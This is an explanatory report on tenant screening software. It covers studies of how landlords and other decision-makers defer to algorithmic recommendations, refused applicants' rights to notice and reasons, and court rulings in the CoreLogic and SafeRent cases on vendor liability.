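Landlords who saw a score were the harshest toward applicants with records. They also asked for deposits that were larger by about 0.35 to 0.4 of a month's rent. According to So, landlords on average showed *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated system even when other valid information is available.

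The score probably did influence the landlords, but those who saw a score also had to click to read the details, so some of them may have been reacting to a missing explanation. Given the uncertainty in the estimates, chance could also account for the 10-point gap between the last two columns for medium-risk applicants. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 21-point gap for high-risk applicants.

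The eviction cases give some reason to doubt that landlords should have relied on their own reading. Landlords who saw the details without a score accepted 74% of applicants whose eviction case had been dismissed, settled or left without a recorded outcome, and 68% of applicants whom a court had ordered out. Landlords who saw a score accepted 65% and 42% of these groups, respectively. The score led landlords to treat a court-ordered eviction as more serious than a filing alone, a distinction that most landlords without a score overlooked even though they had the details. The score may also have kept some applicants with dismissed cases from getting an apartment.

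The landlords' written explanations support the same conclusion. About 110 landlords described how they had used records, and nearly half of these applied a blanket rule to evictions. One would not rent to anyone with an eviction record, regardless of its age or the outcome of the case. A landlord with that rule doesn't defer to software that recommends "decline" for every eviction filing, because he would have refused the applicant anyway. The landlords were less categorical about criminal records, and 60% of them considered details such as the type or date of the offense.

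These results are difficult to apply to a large management company. In the experiment, 87% of the landlords managed fewer than ten units. The landlords had no rent at stake and no boss. They also couldn't finish if they gave the same answer 25 times, which excluded anyone who would have accepted or refused everybody.

For its 2024 survey, TechEquity worked with So to ask 407 Californian landlords what they do with a score or recommendation if the screening company provides one. From the answers offered, 37% chose that they follow it, and 60% chose that they individually review it against the applicant's other characteristics.

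These answers add up to nearly the whole sample, but 34% of the landlords said they receive only the underlying reports, without a score or recommendation. Many of those landlords must have been describing what they would do, or counting something else as a recommendation. The wording also doesn't distinguish landlords who agree with the recommendations from those who defer to them, because a landlord who reviews every recommendation may still accept them all.

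Interviews can show why people follow recommendations, but they are a poor way to measure how often. Eva Rosen, Philip Garboden and Jennifer Cossyleon interviewed and observed 157 landlords in the cheaper rental markets of Baltimore, Cleveland, Dallas and Washington, D.C. According to the American Sociological Association's *Study Explores the Role of Landlords in Housing Discrimination* (2021), they found that professional landlords tended to use algorithms that determine an applicant's eligibility from income, credit, criminal history and past addresses, while small landlords relied on gut feeling.

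Garboden described the first group in Local Housing Solutions' *How Do Landlords' Screening Processes Discriminate Against Tenants?* (2024). A manager at a 200-unit building enters the applicant's details, the computer determines who is eligible, and the manager has little authority to override it. Making an exception could also expose the company to a fair housing lawsuit. A deference rate of 100% among such managers would not show whether they trust the software, because they have little choice.

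The small landlords were free to use their own judgment, which left a lot of room for prejudice. Many thought credit scores were useless for telling good tenants from bad ones among people with low incomes. They met applicants in person and judged them by how they dressed, how quickly they returned paperwork or how they behaved with their children, and some visited applicants at home. Garboden thinks some of the algorithmic approaches are better than gut feeling at treating financially similar applicants alike, but he also argues that these approaches favor people who have faced less hardship and discrimination.

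This doesn't fit well with TechEquity's survey, in which small landlords followed recommendations slightly more often. But the two samples are not very comparable, because Rosen and her colleagues deliberately studied cheaper markets and published three years earlier.

Employees of large landlords described the same lack of discretion in a later study. *Getting to Home* (Greene et al., 2024) drew on 88 interviews with landlords, property managers and executives of rental and screening companies, mostly in San Jose, California, and Durham, North Carolina. One employee had turned away a woman with two children whose debts came from leaving an abusive relationship. Duke Law's *Professor Sara Sternberg Greene discusses the impact of negative records* (2025) reports that the employee sympathized but told her that fair housing law meant "I have to screen you the same as everyone else". Small landlords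 were more flexible if an applicant could explain a bad record with a story they found sympathetic.

That employee evidently set aside her own view of the applicant, so she was clearly deferring, but to a policy and her understanding of the law. She might have done the same with a printed checklist instead of screening software.

### Biased advice in hiring and lending

Researchers who study hiring can isolate the effect of software's advice by changing its recommendations while keeping the candidates the same. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student association, signaled whether each man was White, Black,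 Hispanic or Asian.

Each participant did one round without advice, one with advice that favored neither group and two with biased advice. The researchers invented the advice but based the moderate version of the bias on how real language models had ranked résumés. In the comparison of White and Black candidates for high-status jobs, for example, about 84% of the moderately biased recommendations favored White candidates, as did all of the severely biased ones. Other participants received advice biased the opposite way, against the usual stereotypes.

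Participants who had no advice, or neutral advice, chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the advice favored one group, they favored that group too, up to 90% of the time. They followed advice that contradicted racial stereotypes about as closely as advice that matched them, so the results don't simply reflect their existing prejudice.

This result gives a rough rate of deference. If people would have favored a group half the time on their own and did so 90% of the time with advice, the advice changed at least 40 of every 50 choices (80%) that would have gone the other way. This rate applies only to the condition with the strongest effect.

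The study's design made the advice easy to follow. The researchers chose work histories that other people had rated as similarly good, so a participant who followed a biased recommendation didn't have to pass over someone clearly better. The study shows how recommendations settle close calls, but it is weaker evidence of whether people would follow one that was plainly wrong. Close calls also matter in renting, for applicants near a score threshold. Each participant also saw only a few decisions and might not have noticed a pattern that would be obvious over hundreds.

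Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations by how quickly someone sorts words or pictures. This made them up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. People's opinion of the recommendations also affected how much they followed them, but Wilson and colleagues found that even those who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant were sometimes swayed.

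In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. The job and loan applicants were real people, a separate group of 528 who had added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan, invested it at a profit and decided how much to pay back.

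Each professional made twelve choices, each between two of these applicants. The human resources staff earned more if the person they picked had solved more sums, and the bankers earned more if the person they picked had repaid more. A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality among other facts and strongly favored men. The rest received recommendations from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

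The warning made little difference. Gaudeul and colleagues reported in a conference summary that people were equally likely to follow either AI, and did so in 55% of cases. The fair AI reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, and having a human in charge did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. The EU Policy Lab (2025), also part of the Commission, concluded that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

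The 55% agreement rate is compatible with very little deference to the AI. With two applicants to choose from, someone who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would agree with it half the time. Someone who ignored it but liked the same things, such as a good interview score, would agree more often. The comparison between groups is better evidence that the advice mattered, since the fair AI reduced gender bias.

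One result counts against the idea that software displaces people's judgment. Before choosing, the professionals had stated how much they cared about each characteristic, such as age, education or nationality. Their choices matched these preferences just as closely with an AI as without one.

Advice moved Wilson's participants much more than it moved the professionals in Europe. The European applicants differed in ways the professionals could see and had opinions about, while Wilson's candidates were deliberately similar. The professionals were also paid according to how well their choice performed, and the AI's display showed how each characteristic had affected its grade. Any of these could have made the professionals more independent, but neither team varied all of them, so the two studies can't show which mattered.

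Pay also gave participants in the European study some reason to follow the discriminatory version of the hiring model, because removing gender and nationality lowered the model's measured accuracy from about 91% to 85%. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the model. A property manager who thinks a "decline" is unfair but profitable faces much the same conflict.

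### The effect of the recommendation itself

A recommendation usually conveys information. A "decline" is an instruction to the manager, but it is also a sign that there is something bad in the file. If that sign changes her mind, she has learned something, which is different from going along with a conclusion she still thinks is wrong.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), the economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky. Judges there received explicit recommendations in some cases and not in others, so she could separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the risk information. She found that a lenient recommendation made judges more lenient in borderline cases. Her explanation is that judges could say they had followed the recommendation if a defendant they released went on to commit a violent crime.

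In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess model how a recommendation can change what a person wants, as well as what she believes, which is the only change most theories of advice consider. Her preferences can change because a mistake feels worse, or has worse consequences, if she made it by going against the recommendation.

Suppose a manager gains 10 units from a tenant who pays and loses 40 from one who defaults. If the chance of default is *p*, accepting is worthwhile when 10(1 − *p*) is more than 40*p*, or when *p* is below 20%. Now suppose the software recommends "decline", and a default would add 20 units of regret or blame to her loss. She should then accept only when 10(1 − *p*) is more than 60*p*, or when *p* is below about 14%. An applicant with a 17% risk of default therefore gets the apartment if the software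 makes no recommendation but is refused if it recommends "decline", even if the manager has read the whole file and learned nothing from the recommendation.

In the model, more recommendations are not always better. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a system could withhold some of them so that people use their own information where it is most valuable. For instance, when an applicant's score is close to the threshold, a screening company might show the records without a recommendation. Its customers may not want that if they bought the product to save staff from interpreting records.

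The desire for protection from blame that made Kentucky's judges more lenient would make a leasing agent stricter. A released defendant who commits a crime can embarrass a judge, and a lenient recommendation protects against that. A leasing agent's visible mistake is accepting a tenant who stops paying, so a recommendation to refuse the applicant protects her.

### Overrides that helped and overrides that did not

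Some people do catch the software's mistakes. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong scores, and the researchers compared these with the scores it should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

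This is good evidence that people don't simply follow a computer's recommendations, because the staff were doing real work with serious consequences and disagreeing had a downside for them. They also had information about the family that didn't depend on the score, which gave them a basis for disagreeing. Site staff who cannot open an applicant's record, like WinnResidential's, lack that advantage.

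More overriding does not always lead to better decisions. Hyunjin Kim and colleagues, in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (2024), examined a trial in which algorithms helped an inspections department choose which sites to visit. The algorithms predicted violations better than the department's usual method, but inspectors used their authority to override them, and the better predictions did not lead to better decisions. The inspectors were partly pursuing the organization's other aims, so it would be unfair to blame only stubbornness. Still, a housing provider could reasonably cite the trial as a reason to limit its staff's discretion.

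Overrides can also bring back bias removed from the software. Gaudeul and colleagues report that some professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own discriminatory preferences. German deciders tended to prefer German applicants and Italian deciders tended to prefer Italians, which may be why nationality still affected the decisions after it was removed from the model.

Executives at large landlords also override predictions, before anyone applies. Employees of screening companies told Greene and her colleagues that they had shown large landlords data indicating that medical debt helps predict missed rent. According to Duke Law, the landlords thanked them but still excluded medical debt. They regarded it as bad luck and credit card debt as irresponsible. The executives knew what the vendor's data indicated and decided otherwise on moral grounds, which supports the view that authority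 stays with the firm that chose the settings.

Greene points out a flaw in the policy of excluding medical debt but counting credit card debt: people in a medical emergency often pay by card and then fall behind. An executive who follows this policy may disregard one patient's hospital bill but penalize another for card debt from the same illness. Someone reading the second patient's file could correct for this, but only if the patient had a chance to explain the debt and the reader was free to act on the explanation.

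In the child-welfare study, staff used their separate knowledge of the case to correct wrong scores. Staff in the inspections trial also had their own knowledge but did not improve on the algorithm. Access to information seems necessary for useful overrides, but not sufficient. The staff's aims and the initial quality of the software also matter.

### What is missing for tenant screening

None of these studies followed leasing agents at a large management company as they accepted or overruled recommendations about real applicants. In So's study, most participants were small landlords and the tenants were hypothetical. TechEquity relied on landlords' descriptions of their own habits, and the interviews recorded reasons but did not count decisions. The tally from the CoreLogic lawsuit covers real reports but probably misses exceptions that staff entered elsewhere.

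A management company could fill this gap by having staff decide a random sample of applications before they see the software's recommendation. It could then reread the files on which staff changed their minds, to see whether they had learned something from the recommendation or just deferred to it.

In 2022 the CFPB noted that there was no independent or publicly available evidence that tenant screening reports reliably predict how renters will behave. Without such evidence, when a manager overrules a "decline" recommendation, the disagreement alone doesn't show whether the manager or the recommendation was right.

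Payment records can supply only part of that evidence. If a manager overrules 100 refusals and 92 of those tenants pay their rent, she evidently chose fairly well. But the records can't show how another 900 applicants whose refusals she let stand would have behaved, and they may have been worse risks. To find out, a landlord would have to accept some of them at random, perhaps starting with those just below the threshold, and compare their payments with those of tenants just above it. The landlord would bear the cost of any extra defaults, while most of the benefit would go to applicants the software would have wrongly refused.

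## What a refused applicant is told

An applicant can often spot a mistaken refusal more easily than the building's staff can. She knows whether an eviction case was hers and whether she won it. To use that knowledge, she has to find out what counted against her and reach someone who can change the decision. Federal law helps her less with this when she applies for an apartment than when she applies for a credit card.

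### The notice a landlord must give

The Fair Credit Reporting Act puts the duty to notify on whoever takes the adverse action, which in renting is the housing provider. The section of the U.S. Code titled *Requirements on users of consumer reports* lists what the applicant must receive:

- notice of the adverse action
- the name, address and telephone number of the company that supplied the report
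- a statement that this company did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it
- notice of the right to request a free copy of the report within 60 days
- notice of the right to dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete with that company

A landlord who used a credit score must also give the applicant the score and the main factors that lowered it, on paper or electronically. The landlord can give the rest of the notice orally. The Act defines a credit score in terms of lending, so this rule may not cover scores designed only for tenants.

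The landlord does not have to give a reason for the refusal or name anyone who took part in it. The notice seems designed to help people find and correct bad data, and to do that they need the name of the company that holds the file.

The disclaimer about reasons makes sense when a company has sold only raw records, because the company cannot know how the landlord weighed them or whether somebody else applied first. It makes less sense when the company's own model produced a score and a "decline", because the company may then know more about the reason than the leasing agent does. The landlord must still tell the applicant that the company cannot explain the refusal.

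The duty to give notice also depends on where the information came from. The landlord with four apartments who turned a man down after phoning his last landlord would owe him no notice under this section, because the call was not a consumer report. The Act does let people ask about information from such sources, but only if a lender used it to deny them credit or charge them more for it.

Job candidates have a further protection that renters lack. A company that reports damaging public records to an employer must either tell the candidate when it does so and name the employer, or keep strict procedures to ensure the records are complete and up to date.

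### The reasons a lender must give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires more of lenders. Congress wanted them to tell rejected borrowers something useful, such as that they had changed jobs too recently or already owed too much, according to the 1976 legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. Hearing only that they had failed to meet the lender's standards would not help borrowers.

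Under Regulation B, the CFPB's rule for applying the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender's statement of reasons must be specific and give the main reasons for the refusal. The lender cannot just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score. The CFPB's sample refusal form has a checklist of reasons, with an instruction to complete it every time.

A refusal notice must give the real reason, even if another box on the form comes close. The commentary on a parallel federal rule, which the website CustomsMobile republishes, gives the example of a lender that counts only references from banks. The lender should write "insufficient bank references", because an applicant who reads "insufficient credit references" might get another from a finance company.

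Suppose a lender and a landlord both require a score of at least 600 and refuse someone who scored 598. The lender has to find out what lowered the score, perhaps two late payments, and tell the applicant. A landlord using a tenant score could send its notice without anyone at the company knowing what lowered the score.

The CFPB applied these rules to algorithms in two circulars. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), stated that lenders had to give specific reasons for a refusal even if their models were so complex that the reasons were hard to identify. The second, in 2023, warned that the sample checklist might not include the real reason. According to HousingWire's *CFPB details legal requirements for lenders’ use of A.I*, lenders had to disclose the reasons even if borrowers would be upset to learn what data had counted against them.

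The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. It also withdrew opinions that day on background screening and on what companies must show people who ask for their files. It does not appear to have issued new guidance on algorithmic refusals since.

Lenders must still give reasons when they refuse credit, because that duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, not from the CFPB's withdrawn circulars. Lawyers can still use the circulars in lawsuits (NCLC, 2025). But lenders no longer have a current CFPB statement that using a complicated model doesn't excuse them from giving reasons.

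In April 2026 the CFPB removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* does not list the notice rules among the core changes, and the CFPB's official interpretation still contained those rules after the amendments took effect in July.

### Carmen Arroyo's requests for the file

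Carmen Arroyo was entitled only to the weaker of these two notices, and the letter containing it never reached her. The letter would have told her that CoreLogic could not give specific reasons for the refusal, even though WinnResidential's managers sent applicants to CoreLogic for details.

She called CoreLogic on April 27, 2016, the day after the refusal, and explained that she was her son's conservator, appointed by a court to manage his affairs. The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut reconstructed what followed, largely from CoreLogic's call logs.

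CoreLogic mailed her a form, which she returned in June without her son's Social Security number or proof of his address. She enclosed a copy of her certificate of conservatorship. The certificate stated that it was not valid without the probate court's impressed seal, and no seal was visible on the copy.

CoreLogic sent Mikhail Arroyo's mother a letter asking her to call. The letter went to the nursing home she had listed as her son's address and came back marked "wrong address". CoreLogic's staff wrote in their internal notes that they needed a power of attorney, a document authorizing one person to act for another, and they told her the same when she called in September. Her son could not legally sign one because his injury had left him without the capacity to do so.

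A probate lawyer told her that the conservatorship gave her more rights than a power of attorney would. She told CoreLogic this on November 1, and two weeks later the company agreed to accept the certificate if the seal was visible. She faxed another copy the next day, but the seal did not show this time either. An impressed seal is a raised mark in the paper that a fax machine can easily miss.

CoreLogic left her three messages over the next month, and she did not return them. In December the company told the Connecticut Fair Housing Center what was missing. Nobody presented evidence at trial that she ever sent a copy with a visible seal, and the judge had the impression that she got the file only after she sued in 2018.

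The District Court ruled in 2023 that CoreLogic willfully violated the Fair Credit Reporting Act between June 30 and November 14, 2016, by setting a condition for releasing the applicant's file that his mother could not meet. It awarded him the maximum $1,000 in statutory damages, $3,000 in punitive damages, and attorney's fees. It awarded nothing for his extra months in the nursing home because it could not tell whether an earlier copy of the file would have shortened his stay. The court had no credible evidence that a two-bedroom apartment was available when he applied, and no evidence of why WinnResidential eventually accepted him.

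The Second Circuit reversed this ruling in February 2026. It held that a person has no right to a file until he provides proper identification. Carmen Arroyo had sent a certificate without a visible seal despite clear instructions, so she could not prove that the demand for a power of attorney had kept the file from her.

The court had a point, because she had the burden of proof, and a screening company should be careful about releasing someone's records to another person. But what she did in November is limited evidence of what she would have done in June. By late December she had an advocacy group helping her and had learned about the criminal record, so she needed the file less. If CoreLogic had asked for a visible seal in June, she would have had more than four extra months to provide one. The court accepted, in a footnote on her right to sue, that the file would have let her get the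 charge dismissed earlier.

Neither court decided whether CoreLogic had broken a regulation that requires certain nationwide companies to tell people which documents are missing from a request, because her lawyers had not included that claim in the complaint.

### Correction, reasons and reconsideration

If CoreLogic had sent the file in April 2016, Carmen Arroyo would have seen the shoplifting charge, but probably not how far back WinnResidential's settings reached. CoreLogic also could not have overturned the refusal. The table separates three remedies that are easy to confuse.

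| Remedy | Who can provide it | What federal law gives a refused renter |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a wrong record | Screening company | A right to dispute inaccurate or incomplete information |
| Learning the reason | Someone who knows both the record and how it counted | No general right, though the landlord must disclose the main factors behind a credit score it used |
| Having someone reconsider | Housing provider | No general right, though a disabled applicant can request a reasonable accommodation |

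The shoplifting charge shows why the first remedy cannot replace the third. The Second Circuit described CoreLogic's information as accurate, and in April 2016 the charge was real, pending and against the right person. If Carmen Arroyo had disputed it that month, CoreLogic could have confirmed every detail with the Pennsylvania court, even though her son's injury had made the charge irrelevant to his application.

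Updating the record might not have helped either. After Pennsylvania withdrew the charge in 2017, she could have asked CoreLogic to add the withdrawal. But CrimSAFE put pending and dropped charges in the same column, so with a lookback period of three years or more, it could have found the withdrawn charge and returned the same message.

A prompt reason would have been more useful. If WinnResidential had told her in April that the problem was an old theft charge against her son, she could have answered that he could no longer walk or speak. Her answer would have helped only if someone with the power to accept him had listened. In the SafeRent lawsuit, the management company that refused Mary Louis would not hear an appeal.

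Landlords have a practical objection to a right of reconsideration, because they may have rented the apartment to someone else by the time they finish a review. Holding it empty costs rent and keeps another household waiting. A landlord could instead offer the next vacancy to an applicant whose review succeeds, but that does little for someone who has to move by the end of the month.

### Newer rights in Europe and Colorado

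European Union law can require the company that calculated a score to explain it. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused someone a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the person's credit too low. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the resulting case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), on how much the scoring company had to explain under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law.

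The court held that the company must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. The company cannot just hand over a formula, but it may be enough to show how different data would have changed the result. For example, an applicant who scored 598 might learn that she would have scored 620 without one late payment.

If the company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's.

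The European right to an explanation applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, so a landlord whose staff really consider each application may fall outside it. An explanation can help someone contest a refusal, but it does not guarantee a different decision.

Colorado has passed a law that treats the three remedies separately. Governor Jared Polis approved it on May 14, 2026, and it covers housing as well as fields such as employment and lending, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027. USFN's *Colorado Recalibrates AI Compliance Rules* explains that the law applies to technology whose scores, classifications or recommendations "materially influence" the decision. Most tenant screening recommendations seem to fit, although a landlord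 might argue that a bare "Record(s) Found" does not influence the decision enough.

The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, describes a disclosure after an adverse outcome, a right to correct factually wrong data, and a right to request "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The state attorney general enforces the law and, until 2030, must first give a company 60 days' notice and a chance to fix the alleged violation.

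How much a refused renter will learn depends partly on rules the Colorado attorney general must adopt by the day the law takes effect. The attorney general's *ADMT Chatbot Act Rulemaking* (August 2026) covers both disclosures and consumer rights. In a case like Arroyo's, a request for review could have put his injury and the charge before the same person, who would have needed permission to depart from the settings.

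## Court rulings on whether recommending is deciding

A refused applicant who has learned what counted against her may still not know whom to sue, because the landlord and the screening company can each blame the other. Judges in Massachusetts, New York, California and Luxembourg have considered whether a company that only scores or recommends can be responsible for a refusal. They gave different answers, partly because they applied different laws and partly because some had heard evidence and others had only read a complaint.

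### The manager that would not override a score

Mary Louis, a 54-year-old Black woman, applied for an apartment at Granada Highlands, which Metropolitan Management Group managed. She had a housing voucher, a federal subsidy for low-income tenants, which covered about 69% of her rent. According to her complaint, Metropolitan's refusal letter said that its screening service had denied her tenancy and that her SafeRent Score was too low for Metropolitan's standards.

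The letter therefore gave two accounts of who had made the decision. Louis offered references from a landlord and an employer, but Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and "cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening". She ended up in an apartment that cost $200 more a month and was in an area with more crime.

Another management company refused Monica Douglas, who also had a voucher, after a SafeRent screening. She appealed with the help of a housing advocacy group, and the company accepted her. Its staff could evidently override SafeRent's result, so when Metropolitan said "cannot", it was probably describing its own policy. The statement could still have been true if Metropolitan's software blocked the move-in after a "decline", as CoreLogic's "Move-In Security" feature did.

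Louis and Douglas sued SafeRent in May 2022, and Louis also sued Metropolitan. SafeRent was already fighting Carmen Arroyo's lawsuit in Connecticut under its former name, CoreLogic.

SafeRent Solutions (2022) asked the court to dismiss the case because the company "does not make housing decisions". It argued that each landlord chose its own minimum score, could change it depending on how full the building was, and could make exceptions. As evidence from the two women's experiences, it cited Metropolitan's letter, which referred to "our tenancy standards", and the fact that Douglas got her apartment despite her score. SafeRent also argued that it was not the landlords' agent, because it gave them advice and did not deal with anyone else on their behalf.

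In *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Judge Angel Kelley (2023) let the main claims proceed. The Fair Housing Act forbids anyone to refuse to rent a home, or "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race. She read the quoted phrase as referring to results, so a company could violate it without being a landlord.

The plaintiffs alleged that landlords could not change SafeRent's algorithm and chose a minimum score without knowing how SafeRent calculated the scores. They also alleged that SafeRent had marketed its product as a way to "automate human judgment". Kelley reasoned that if all this was true, SafeRent effectively controlled the decision even though landlords set the minimum score.

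A judge has to accept a plaintiff's factual claims when deciding whether to dismiss a case, so this ruling shows only that a company selling scores *can* be liable. The plaintiffs would still have had to prove how much landlords relied on the score.

The plaintiffs would also have had to prove a disparate impact. Their argument began with the voucher, which was not factored into the score. If Louis's rent had been $2,000, a housing agency would have paid about $1,380 directly to the landlord, and she would have owed $620. A history of unpaid debts is a weaker sign of a landlord's risk when an agency guarantees two-thirds of the rent. SafeRent replied that she was still responsible for her share, and that HUD's handbook let owners reject voucher holders for poor credit.

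The plaintiffs also cited October 2021 median credit scores of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for White consumers. Kelley inferred that a tenant score based largely on credit history would lead to more refusals of Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent objected that national credit figures do not show who got apartments. It added that voucher holders might have better credit than other low-income people, because housing authorities can refuse vouchers to people with bad credit.

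These objections are reasonable, but they would have needed evidence that SafeRent had and the plaintiffs did not. Kelley declined to penalize the plaintiffs for not knowing how the model weighed each factor, because SafeRent kept the weights secret.

Massachusetts' housing discrimination law lists the kinds of people it covers, such as owners and their agents, but it also prohibits helping someone else to discriminate. SafeRent could therefore be liable for aiding a landlord's unlawful refusal even if the landlord alone made the decision. Kelley dismissed claims under the state's consumer protection law because the plaintiffs had not alleged that SafeRent acted egregiously.

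Metropolitan also asked her to dismiss the claims against it, and she refused. Blaming the screening service in its letter had not protected it.

### What SafeRent agreed to change

SafeRent settled before trial. It agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, including up to $1.175 million for rejected applicants, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*. The court awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $1.1 million in fees and costs.

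The settlement also restricts SafeRent's product for at least five years. When an applicant has a voucher, SafeRent may not send the landlord an "approve" or "decline" based on its score unless civil rights experts have validated the model for fairness. Otherwise it can send only background information, without a score. It must also train its customers on how its scoring models differ and on the models' limitations for voucher holders.

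A landlord who receives only background information can still refuse a voucher holder over an old debt, but the landlord has to decide that the debt matters. A manager like Metropolitan could no longer say that it cannot override the screening result. This might help applicants, since landlords in Wonyoung So's experiment accepted more people with high-risk records when they saw the details than when they saw a score. None of the fictional applicants had vouchers, so the effect on real voucher holders could differ.

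The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) covers voucher holders who were refused housing in Massachusetts because of their SafeRent Score. Most of them had to have been refused after May 25, 2021, but for Black and Hispanic applicants the cutoff was a year earlier. SafeRent did not admit liability. The order dismissed the claims against SafeRent but did not resolve Louis's claims against Metropolitan.

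### Why CoreLogic won on appeal

Six days before Kelley ruled, the trial judge in Connecticut decided that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to CoreLogic's part in refusing Mikhail Arroyo housing. Kelley explained in a footnote that she was not following that decision because the Connecticut judge had heard evidence at a trial and the case was about criminal records rather than a score.

The Second Circuit upheld CoreLogic's victory on February 20, 2026, but for a different reason. It held that the Act does not exempt any type of defendant. Courts had already accepted that banks, insurers, real estate agents and local governments could make housing unavailable. The court also noted that Congress amended the Act in 1988 to protect landlords who refuse people convicted of making or distributing drugs. Congress would not have needed to make that change if the Act never applied to refusals over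 criminal records.

CoreLogic won because it had not proximately caused the refusal, meaning that its conduct was not connected closely enough to the harm for the law to hold it responsible. The Second Circuit took its standard for proximate cause from *Bank of America v. City of Miami* (2017), in which Miami blamed banks' discriminatory mortgages for foreclosures that had reduced the city's tax revenue. The Supreme Court held that the harm had to be directly related to the banks' conduct, not merely foreseeable.

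Under the *first-step rule*, a defendant is responsible for harm that happens at the first step after its conduct. If other people's choices come in between, the harm is usually too remote. The Second Circuit reasoned that CoreLogic had supplied a tool, and that WinnResidential then made a series of choices before Arroyo was refused. It listed five decisions that belonged to the customer:

1. how to configure CrimSAFE, including which records counted and for how long
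2. which employees could see the full records
3. what message would accompany the result and appear in a refusal letter
4. whether a result would lead to action or further investigation, and whether to send a letter
5. whether to approve or refuse the applicant

This list is good evidence that WinnResidential had formal authority, but weaker evidence that anyone used that authority to consider Arroyo. A company can make the first three decisions once, years before an applicant applies. The last two concern the individual applicant, but a site manager who can't open the record may treat them as already settled.

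The outcome also depends on which act the court treats as CoreLogic's conduct. Several choices came between supplying CrimSAFE to WinnResidential and the refusal, but the refusal came almost immediately after CoreLogic sent "Record(s) Found" to the site manager in April 2016. The court treated supplying the product as the relevant conduct. It had a reason to do so, because WinnResidential had chosen the settings that produced the message.

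Carmen Arroyo's lawyers argued that CoreLogic could have prevented the harm by leaving out old records and charges that had not led to convictions. The court said that federal law allows companies to report such charges for seven years, and that merely making them available to a landlord does not violate the Fair Housing Act. The lawyers also blamed CoreLogic for hiding the records from site staff, but the court said WinnResidential had chosen to restrict access.

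One argument Arroyo's lawyers made relied on the *cat's paw* theory, named after a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a biased supervisor made false complaints about an employee, and a vice president who believed them fired him. The Supreme Court held that the employer could be liable for the supervisor's bias even though someone else had made the final decision. Arroyo's lawyers wanted to treat CoreLogic like the supervisor and WinnResidential like the vice president.

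The Second Circuit rejected the comparison because the theory applies when the decision-maker is only a conduit for someone else's discriminatory intent. CoreLogic had supplied accurate information under criteria WinnResidential chose, and had told WinnResidential to apply its own policies. The evidence at trial did not show that WinnResidential was carrying out CoreLogic's policies.

That seems right for the two companies. The site manager better fits the role of the cat in the cat's paw theory, because she passed on a refusal that followed from her own executives' criteria. But this would only lead back to WinnResidential, which had already settled. The theory would also be awkward to use against a company that sells a score, because a model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it.

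The court found that WinnResidential's policies, even if unlawful, had not come from CoreLogic. It did not decide whether refusing people over such records had a disparate impact on Hispanic applicants. The ruling therefore does not protect a landlord from the same claim. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it, the ruling binds federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, but not courts in Massachusetts, where Kelley sits.

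The ruling also makes it harder for advocacy groups to sue. The Second Circuit held that spending money to oppose CoreLogic's practices did not entitle the Connecticut Fair Housing Center to bring its own claim. In the SafeRent case, Kelley had allowed a claim by a nonprofit that helps tenants find apartments, but she ruled before the 2024 Supreme Court decision that the appeals court relied on. If groups like these can't sue, legal challenges depend more on refused applicants, who often don't know which company's software the landlord used.

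### The government's argument for holding vendors liable

The federal government had asked the appeals court for a different result. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in November 2023, argued that CoreLogic's lack of control over the final decision was relevant but should not settle the case.

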